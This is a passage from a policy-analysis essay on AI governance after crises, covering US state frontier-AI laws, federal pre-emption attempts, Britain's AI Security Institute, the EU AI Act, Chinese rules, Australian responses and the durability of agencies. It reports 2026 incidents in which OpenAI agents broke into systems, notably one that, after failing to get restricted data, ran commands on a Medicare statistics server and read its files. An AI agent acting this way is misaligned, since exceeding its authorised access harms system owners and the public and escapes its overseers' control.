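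The laws reach well beyond the three states because they apply to any developer whose models people there can use. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. The duties are modest, though. A developer must publish a plan and not misrepresent its compliance with it, but it largely decides what the plan says and can change it later. No state official approves a model before release. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, while most of Illinois's duties, including the audits, do not start until January 2028.

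### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but Congress has repeatedly declined to use this power on AI. After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, Trump tried to weaken those laws with his order that December. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft statement claiming that some state laws were invalid where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law. The FTC's argument looks especially weak against the frontier laws, since no federal statute on frontier safety exists for them to conflict with.

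Pressure from companies and the federal government can weaken a state law without a court victory. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it. But in Connecticut that spring, the governor signed a broad AI bill even though an industry group had asked him to veto it.

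In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a draft of what became the FRONTIER Act by 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes how it tried to combine federal rules with a temporary block on state ones. The version they introduced on 23 July still barred new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 19 November Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand. The timing of this change fits the Democratic victory on 3 November better than it fits the break-in, because the sponsors kept the bar in place a week after Hugging Face's disclosure.

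Even defenders of state authority want the federal government to handle some AI risks. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants Washington to oversee national and international risks, and the states to govern how people use AI in areas the states already regulate. Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Much of what the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois address would fall under that federal role, so those laws may lose some supporters if Congress passes a strong law of its own.

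State legislatures may do more before then. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states, and many winning candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance.

### Verdict

These verdicts cover the state laws on frontier AI, with governors and state legislatures counted as political leaders.

1. *Agencies originate policy in quiet periods: fails.* Legislators wrote the laws with help from outside experts and companies. No security agency is known to have proposed any of them.

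2. *Leaders' interventions cluster after crises: fails.* SB 53 had no crisis behind it, legislators passed the RAISE Act and SB 315 before the break-in, and the two later California measures began as bills in early 2025.

3. *The interventions change the course: holds, modestly.* The laws created binding duties that the federal government had chosen not to impose, but the largest companies were already doing part of what they require.

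4. *The resulting institutions last: undecided.* The oldest of the laws is little more than a year old. Congress could override all of them, and Colorado replaced its broader law within two years.

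## Britain, the European Union, China and Australia

The common account might apply only to governments like that of the United States, which has very large security agencies and a president who shares power with an independent legislature. Britain, the European Union, China and Australia have had to decide how to govern the same kinds of AI model through different institutions.

### Britain: an institute without a statute

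In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, at a summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park that November. No AI disaster had happened, and no security agency is known to have proposed the idea.

Intelligence officials were involved from the beginning. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ (the British counterpart of the NSA) and a deputy national security adviser. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). It told AISI to concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and crime, dropped bias and free speech from its work, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Its main task is still testing models,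 so it counts here as a civilian body, like CAISI.

AISI has no statutory basis and tests models only when developers agree. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. The Trump administration then blocked foreign testing bodies from accessing such models. By 12 October AISI had resumed its tests, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Even if a British law required companies to cooperate, Washington could still forbid them from doing so.

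In 2024, Labour promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. A Tony Blair Institute report that year advised against making the AI Safety Institute a regulator, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. The promised bill never appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

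After the break-ins of July 2026, the pressure for a law came from members of Parliament outside the government. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. The same month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to prohibit superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills like his rarely become law without the government's support.

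In November the Commons committee on business and science made more detailed recommendations, including a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause dangerous training and tests, block a model's deployment and suspend a service. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the committee found, including the lack of any legal power to access models. The committee wanted ministers to decide which risks were acceptable, AISI to supply the evidence and the regulator to enforce those decisions.

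Ministers have preferred to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. They are considering a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the October plans contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. She told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the duty might fall only on operators of essential services, the likely victims. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI. The government was still rejecting another peer's proposal for a single cyber regulator when Mondaq published its *Digital Explainer*.

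### The European Union: a law before any disaster

Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI in 2019, before she became president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses and require checks and documentation for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A model with many uses did not fit this scheme, because its developer might not know how customers would use it.

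National governments, which share lawmaking power with the European Parliament, began to discuss general-purpose systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. ChatGPT made the question much more prominent, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models". That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. The compromise of December 2023 had two tiers:

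- All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.
- Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

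Security agencies had little chance to originate the EU's AI Act. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Police forces, however, had allies among the national governments, which won exceptions to a ban on live facial recognition.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

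The Commission had prepared for enforcement by publishing a code of practice in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. There is little public evidence yet of how the Commission will use its new powers, and a case that ends in a fine would probably take longer than four months. The act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It is less clear how far its duties apply to models used only inside a company, as in several of the 2026 break-ins.

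Meanwhile the EU delayed much of the original law. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Technical standards were late, and companies had complained about the cost. The amendments were mainly meant to postpone rules, but they also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, in response to an outcry in January over images that users had made with xAI's Grok.

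### China: rival ministries or central control

Scholars of China have argued since the 1980s about how far its leaders control policy. The theory of "fragmented authoritarianism", associated with Kenneth Lieberthal, holds that ministries and provinces with overlapping powers bargain over policy, and that officials adapt central orders to their own interests. The opposing view is that the Communist Party directs government, industry and the armed forces as a single system. Xi Jinping's concentration of power has given this view more support.

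China's early AI policy looked fragmented. Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, described it as part of a "broad and incoherent" effort to govern by digital means. Four central bodies issued a joint AI plan in 2016, and the State Council, the cabinet, issued a grander one in 2017. "To develop AI" became a slogan that officials had considerable room to interpret, and local governments competed to look advanced. Guangzhou, for example, used facial recognition to cut the time needed to register a business from three days to ten minutes.

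Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that Chinese provinces and companies keep some freedom where growth is the main aim, but the Party takes control of technologies it considers strategically vital. China aimed to make 70 per cent of its own semiconductors by 2025 but, by one estimate, had reached only 30 per cent in 2024. Bartley argues that American export bans showed central planners that subsidies and local initiative were not enough. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries. Bartley dates the shift towards central control to 2022, but one of the two plans he cites as evidence came out in 2021, so the shift may have begun before the chip limits of October 2022.

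China's rules on chatbots are a different test, because they restrict companies rather than support them. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, published draft rules on generative AI. The draft required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Seven bodies jointly issued the final version that July. It required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted models that a company does not offer to the public. Providers still had to keep politically forbidden content out of their models' answers, and those able to influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment.

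The drafting kept the Party's limits on political content but reduced the burdens on industry. That fits the hybrid, but generative AI was already a strategic technology, and its importance seems to have brought companies lighter rules as well as closer direction. The seven signatures alone are weak evidence of bargaining, since ministries may co-sign a policy they did not help shape. The changes between the drafts are better evidence, though they do not show who asked for them.

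China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. These rules were meant to prevent emotional dependence, a social risk that the central government has reason to control closely. No single disaster in China is publicly known to have prompted either set of rules.

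It is hard to say whether an agency or a leader made the Cyberspace Administration's policies, because this state regulator is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, and the same officials work for both.

### Australia: an agent in the Medicare portal

Australia had recently moved away from binding AI rules. Its government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. A week later it put ten planned mandatory "guardrails" on hold, according to Johnson (2025) in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*.

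Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, by creating an Office of AI in his department and promising national standards in law by early 2027. His *AI in Australia's interests* concentrates on data centres' use of electricity and water and on artists' copyright, and mentions safety only briefly. Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). At the time, the government did not yet know that an AI agent had entered one of its websites.

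Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medical care. After failing to get restricted data from another agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public page. It then read parts of the internal program files, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

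Emails and text messages released to Parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, show how slowly the news travelled.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours later |
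| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to the minister for government services |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public, when Albanese announced it in New York |

The AI Safety Institute became involved late because the investigators were treating the incident as an ordinary cyberattack. In a text message, a minister's aide suggested informing the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". On 18 September an official briefing for the minister described the incident as low impact, with no regulatory implications.

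Political leaders also called the damage minor, but they took a different view of the regulatory implications. Albanese set up a taskforce and complained about OpenAI's delay. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a hearing of the joint committee in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undetected without the company's email, which meant that fire-alarm oversight depended on the company that had caused the harm.

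Six days later the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies, and early access to new models for security agencies as a condition of training in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

On 10 November the government promised a new regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that all six announced duties reflect recommendations in the committee's letter. This suggests that legislators supplied the content, but The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reports accusations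 that the government vetted the letter. If it did, the match is weaker evidence that the ideas came from legislators.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review led by the prime minister's department. One was to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the police have not opened an investigation into OpenAI.

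The committee's final report added proposals for evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies and for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also recommended that regulators not use a company's own incident reports to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This would encourage companies to report incidents early, but could let careless ones off lightly.

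The Medicare incident probably changed the government's course, since the July plan had no regulator for frontier models and the November plan did. But Albanese was already preparing a bill, and officials had ideas about binding duties from the shelved guardrails. In Kingdon's terms, the incident opened a policy window while a suitable law was being drafted. Ministers expect to introduce legislation for the new duties in 2027 and have not said which companies it will cover.

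Australia's response went further than Washington's, though the harm was small. The victim was a popular public service, and Australia has no leading frontier developer to protect. But its government wants foreign companies to train models there, so strict rules could cost it investment.

### How the form of government changes the test

In Britain and Australia, the prime minister normally commands a majority in the lower house, so a promise to legislate is more credible than a US president's. But a government can drop a policy before Parliament votes on it, as Australia's did with its proposed guardrails. Parliamentary committees can expose a problem and draft a remedy, but they depend on ministers to act, and neither country has a committee like the American Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

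The EU divides power further. Normally only the Commission can propose a law, and both the Parliament and a large majority of national governments must agree to it. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, so a European statute may easily miss the two-year limit for responding to a crisis. A law is also hard to repeal once passed. The same institutions can still postpone its duties before they begin, which is easier than removing them later because nobody relies on them yet.

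China presents a different problem for the second prediction. The Party can suppress news of an accident, so a response to a crisis may look to outsiders like policy made in a quiet period. Because no other party can take power, only the ten-year test can show whether a Chinese institution has lasted.

### Verdict

1. *Agencies originate policy in quiet periods: fails, with China unclear.* Politicians and civilian officials led in Britain, the EU and Australia. In China the internet regulator drafted the rules, but it is too close to the Party leadership for the prediction to apply cleanly.

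2. *Leaders' interventions cluster after crises: fails.* The British institute, the AI Act and, on the public record, both sets of Chinese rules had no crisis behind them. The EU's ban on sexual images followed a scandal. Australia's planned regulator would be the clearest case in favour if Parliament creates it.

3. *The interventions change the course: mixed.* The AI Act created duties that had not existed, and Australia's leaders rejected the view that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. Britain created a respected testing body but put no duty on developers.

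4. *The resulting institutions last: undecided.* AISI survived a change of party in 2024, but like CAISI it had no binding powers to lose. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models survived the 2026 amendments, while many of its other duties have yet to begin.

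## Which institutional changes last after a crisis

Congress created the surveillance court by statute in 1978, and it still operates. Biden's reporting duty for AI developers, which rested on an executive order, ended after less than 15 months. These two cases cannot establish that the legal basis made the difference, because they also differ in their decade, their technology and the companies they affected. Political scientists have compared hundreds of US agencies, and their counts give a better idea of what makes an institution last.

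### How often agencies end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) used the government's official manual to list the 426 federal agencies founded from 1946 to 1997, and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 per cent, as in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis gave it as 62. Scholars had long assumed that federal agencies last more or less forever. Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but his sample missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973.

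Lewis counted an agency as gone if the government abolished it with all its functions, or changed its name, location and functions together. He then estimated the chance that a surviving agency would end in a given year (the hazard rate). In his model, agencies created by statute ran about half the risk of those created by executive action (coefficient −0.73, hazard ratio 0.48). The risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the founding president. It more than tripled when control of both Congress and the presidency passed from one party to the other.

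Suppose, for illustration, that an agency created by executive action has a 4 per cent chance of ending each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is then 0.96^10, or about 66 per cent. A statute seems to halve the yearly risk, which would raise the ten-year chance to about 82 per cent. If an opposing president is in office for the whole decade, the chances fall to about 50 per cent without a statute and 71 per cent with one.

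The data stop in 1997, and Lewis did not record whether a crisis came before an agency's founding. He also left out advisory bodies and offices too small for the manual, and several of the new AI bodies fall into one of these groups. A statute may also do less for an agency's survival than it appears to, because Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that many members already support, and that support would help the agency survive even without a statute.

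Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians may wait to end a new agency until they have learned more about how it performs, because ending it is costly and hard to reverse. An agency that has survived one change of party may still be in this waiting period, so it is too early to conclude that it will last.

### Orders and statutes

Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, compared 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995 by the way each one began.

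| How the agency began | Number | Average life in years | Share with fixed terms for appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 | 31% |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 0% |
| Order by a department or agency head | 172 | 12.1 | 0% |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 18.6 | 10% |

Under a reorganisation plan, the president sent Congress a proposal that took effect unless Congress objected. The Environmental Protection Agency was created this way. On average, agencies created by such plans lasted as long as those created by statute, which suggests that Congress's consent matters more than the legal form. These averages are rough because many of the agencies still existed when the count ended. An agency founded in 1990 would be counted as lasting only a few years, however secure it was. Lewis's hazard model corrects for this, so it is better evidence.

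When presidents create agencies without a statute, they accept that the agencies will be shorter-lived in return for more control over them. Howell and Lewis found that independent boards or commissions ran 13 per cent of the agencies that presidents and their appointees created alone, compared with 31 per cent of those created by statute. Presidents could also dismiss the heads of the agencies created without a statute more easily.

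An executive order can still be a good way to start an institution. President Kennedy used one in 1961 to create the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to poorer countries, after Republicans had called the idea a "juvenile experiment". By the time Congress considered a statute, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and closing it would have meant a fight with its supporters. The NSA, which was created by presidential directive, has lasted more than 70 years.

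Agencies also seem to last longer when they are protected from the president. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found this for agencies with features such as fixed terms. Those features may protect less now, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent boards while their lawsuits continued.

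Good performance may do little to protect an agency from closure. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of media attention. Britain's AI Security Institute has so far been an exception.

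### What Sputnik left behind

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but it suggested that Soviet rockets would soon be able to carry warheads to American cities. It therefore counts as a crisis for the same reason as the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Within a year the US government had created two agencies and passed a major education law.

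Defense Secretary Neil McElroy founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to take charge of space projects that the armed services were fighting over. By the end of 1959 it had lost nearly all of them to the services and to NASA, the new civilian space agency. ARPA had no founding statute, and agencies without one usually don't last long. It survived by replacing its original work with other research, including the computer network that preceded the internet, and is now called DARPA.

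Congress created NASA by statute in July 1958. The new agency took over an existing aeronautics committee with laboratories and about 8,000 staff, so it could start work almost at once. NASA has kept its purpose, though its share of federal spending has fallen from more than 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to less than half a per cent.

The National Defense Education Act followed in September 1958, with student loans and money for teaching science and foreign languages. Officials and senators had wanted federal education aid for years. Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, suggested presenting it as a defence measure, which made it much harder to oppose. The act's loan programme continued under other names until 2017.

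### Homeland Security and the intelligence director

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush set up a homeland security office in the White House and opposed calls in Congress for a new department. In June 2002 he reversed himself and proposed a department larger than anyone else had suggested. The law he signed that November created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) out of 22 existing agencies, including the Customs Service, the Coast Guard and an animal disease laboratory.

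*Crisis Bureaucracy*, by Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, gives two reasons for the reversal. Bush did not want to lose a major fight with Congress, which was moving towards a department with or without him. More importantly, they argue, a very large department served his domestic aims. An agency given new security duties but no extra money would have to neglect some of its older ones, such as the Coast Guard's environmental work, and the administration had little enthusiasm for much of this regulatory work.

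Cohen and her colleagues cite Bush's promise that the merger would not raise spending. The White House also considered adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, and it went ahead despite warnings from some of its own aides that the merger could harm security. The argument about motive is still an inference, because a president might promise not to raise spending simply to win votes, and might want a big department because it looks decisive. Cohen and her colleagues leave open how far Bush and his advisers consciously planned to weaken the older duties. Their account of the effects is more secure, since legislators and agency staff could see at the time that those duties were at risk.

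The strongest agencies stayed out of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, points out that the FBI and the CIA, which had the most to do with preventing attacks, kept their independence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states and cities with disasters, had fewer powerful allies and lost its independence. Birkland argues that the attacks gave little reason for this change, because emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well. FEMA then lost its role in preparing for disasters to another part of DHS, and Congress returned it only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

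Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in December 2004, more than three years after the September 11 attacks and five months after the 9/11 Commission recommended it. Before then, the head of the CIA was supposed to coordinate all the intelligence agencies but controlled less than a fifth of their money. The Defense Secretary controlled the rest. The Pentagon's allies in Congress made sure the new director could not override the legal powers of existing departments, so the NSA stayed inside the Defense Department. Congress was also reluctant to reorganise itself. Ten years after the attacks, a Hoover Institution essay called it the least reformed part of the intelligence system.

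### Two bodies for cybersecurity

In December 2020 the public learned that Russian spies had entered US government networks through software from SolarWinds. In May 2021 President Biden ordered DHS, by executive order, to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major intrusions much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its members were officials and outside experts with other jobs, and they could not force anyone to give evidence.

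The board nonetheless published a severe report in April 2024. It found that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and criticised the company's security culture. The Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it power to demand documents, but Congress did not act. DHS could therefore dismiss the board's members without Trump revoking Biden's order. It did so in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and dismissed the members of the department's other advisory committees at the same time.

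The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also part of DHS, has a firmer legal basis. Congress created it by statute in November 2018 from an existing office, and it can order civilian federal agencies to fix weaknesses in their systems. Trump fired its first director in 2020 for saying that year's election had been secure, and many Republicans later accused the agency of censorship. It survived, but it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

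This comparison suggests that institutions created by statute last longer, but the two bodies differed in more than legal form. CISA had thousands of employees and did daily work that other agencies relied on. A part-time board that wrote one report at a time would have been easier to close even if Congress had created it.

### What survives besides the name

| Body | Name | Powers | Staff and money | Purpose |
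|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA, 1958 | Survives as DARPA | Still funds research | Large budget | Changed within two years |
| NASA, 1958 | Survives | Intact | Much smaller share of spending than in the 1960s | Kept |
| DHS, 2002 | Survives | Intact | Large | Security, at some cost to older duties |
| Director of National Intelligence, 2004 | Survives | Limited from the start | Director announced staff cuts of over 40 per cent in 2025 | Kept, with AI added for its current holder |
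| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2021 | The order still provided for it after the dismissals | Never had power to compel evidence | Lost all its members in January 2025 | Investigation stopped |
| CISA, 2018 | Survives | Mostly intact | Lost about a third of its staff in 2025 | Cyber defence kept, election work cut back |

Lewis's data mostly measure whether an organisation still exists. By that measure, the intelligence director's office and CISA are both successes, even though a hostile or indifferent administration has made each much weaker. Statutes seem to protect an agency's name and legal powers fairly well, but they protect its staff less well, because a president can leave posts empty and Congress sets its funding every year.

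An agency's work can also outlast the agency. When Congress abolishes an agency, it usually gives the work to another one, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission. Lewis's count would include the Commission among the agencies that ended, even though reactor licensing continued.

### Crises that changed very little

Al Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in August 1998 and killed 224 people. George Tenet, who headed the CIA and was responsible for coordinating the other agencies, wrote in a December memo that "we are at war" with Osama bin Laden. The FBI apparently never received the memo. Like the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center, the embassy bombings led to new counterterrorism programmes but no reorganisation of the intelligence agencies.

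There had been plenty of proposals. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart traced what became of those in twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, by official commissions, government bodies and think tanks. The studies made 514 recommendations, of which 340 concerned intelligence. The agencies and the politicians overseeing them fully carried out 35 of the 340, or 10 per cent, and several of those only called for further study. They carried out 30 in part and 7 to an unknown extent. They did nothing about the other 268.

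Zegart counted every recommendation, not just the ones that later looked wise, so her study largely avoids the usual objection that anyone can find the right warning after a disaster. In a 2007 post on hindsight bias, she wrote that 84 per cent of the recommendations dealt with four problems, including poor information sharing, that investigators later blamed for the failure to stop the attacks.

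Her count treats a minor change to staff training as equal to a new head of intelligence. She also acknowledges that governments sometimes appoint commissions to delay action and that some proposals were never realistic. In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange with her, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long challenged her wider argument about why the agencies failed to adapt. The low rate of adoption is easier to accept than any single explanation for it. Her explanation combines officials' habits, politicians' weak incentives to take on reform, and the many points at which someone in Congress can block it. When Tenet required officers to serve in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks, every agency, including his own, ignored him.

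Cases like these rarely appear in histories of reform, which creates a selection bias. If five of 20 crises led to new agencies and four of those agencies lasted, a historian who studied only the new agencies would report that 80 per cent of reforms succeed. A historian who started from the list of crises would find a lasting result in only 20 per cent. Kaufman's study of long-lived agencies had a similar flaw.

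In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland chose cases by type of event, so his comparison includes events that led to no new policy. He studied aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes, and concluded that attention turns into new policy only when there is news coverage, a problem that matters to a large part of the public, organised advocates and existing proposals. Four kinds of American disaster are too few to show how much each condition contributes, and advocates often become visible only once they have won.

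Birkland also distinguished between passing new laws and changing behaviour. From 1988 a federal programme paid for work to reduce damage from natural disasters, such as moving buildings away from floodplains. Until mid-1996 the programme cost less than 2 per cent as much as general disaster relief, and a state could get the money only after a disaster. In 1997 FEMA started Project Impact, which helped communities to prepare in advance. Members of Congress credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in February 2001, but the Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective. Birkland thinks the project was easy to end partly because FEMA's director had started it without a mandate from Congress and because few local supporters defended it.

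### Four conditions for lasting

The evidence is strongest for a *statutory basis*, because Lewis's figures, Howell and Lewis's averages and most of the individual cases agree. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the law itself and how much from the political support that got it through Congress. The statute also has to contain the duty, which the 2022 pandemic law did not.

An agency's *own budget and staff* should help it last, but the statistical evidence is weak. Lewis found no clear effect from a separate line in the federal budget or from the size of an agency's budget. This may be because he measured survival, and an agency with very little money can exist for years without doing much. Having its own budget and staff probably matters more for whether an agency keeps its powers and purpose than for whether it continues to exist.

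The evidence that an *organised constituency*, meaning people outside the agency who will fight for it, helps an agency last comes only from individual cases, such as the Peace Corps, which had one, and Project Impact, which largely did not. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since agencies that last have more time to win supporters.

*Fit with existing agencies' interests* has similar support. The FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon all limited what Congress could build after 2001. But an institution can survive a poor fit. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lasted 31 years even though it annoyed several heads of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strong agencies may have more influence over how a new body is set up than over whether it survives.

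### The AI measures of 2023 to 2026

The ratings in the last column of this table are judgements, based on the four conditions, of whether each measure would keep its powers and purpose through a change of party in the White House. They are not forecasts.

| Measure | Statutory basis | Own budget and staff | Organised constituency | Fit with existing agencies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
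| CAISI | None of its own | Small: reportedly $10 million a year | Some AI companies and safety researchers | Mixed: it helps the NSA, which has taken over part of its role | Weak for its purpose, stronger for its existence |
| White House accord | None | None | Six companies that prefer it to regulation | Good: it takes nothing from any agency | Weak |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | Led by officials with other full-time jobs | None visible | Good so far: it has no power over the members' agencies | Very weak |
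| State AI laws | Yes, in each state | Depends on the state | Safety groups and some large developers | Good with state enforcers, poor with the Trump administration | Fairly strong, unless Congress overrides them |

A short statute giving CAISI a guaranteed right to test models would improve its position more than a larger budget alone.

The state laws look the most durable because no president can revoke them, though the developers who now accept them might come to prefer a single federal law.

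The Super Intelligence Force seems unlikely to last in its present form. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing authorities, which would not require a new law. But a temporary body can have lasting effects if Congress adopts its proposals. The 9/11 Commission's main recommendation became law four months after the commission closed in August 2004.
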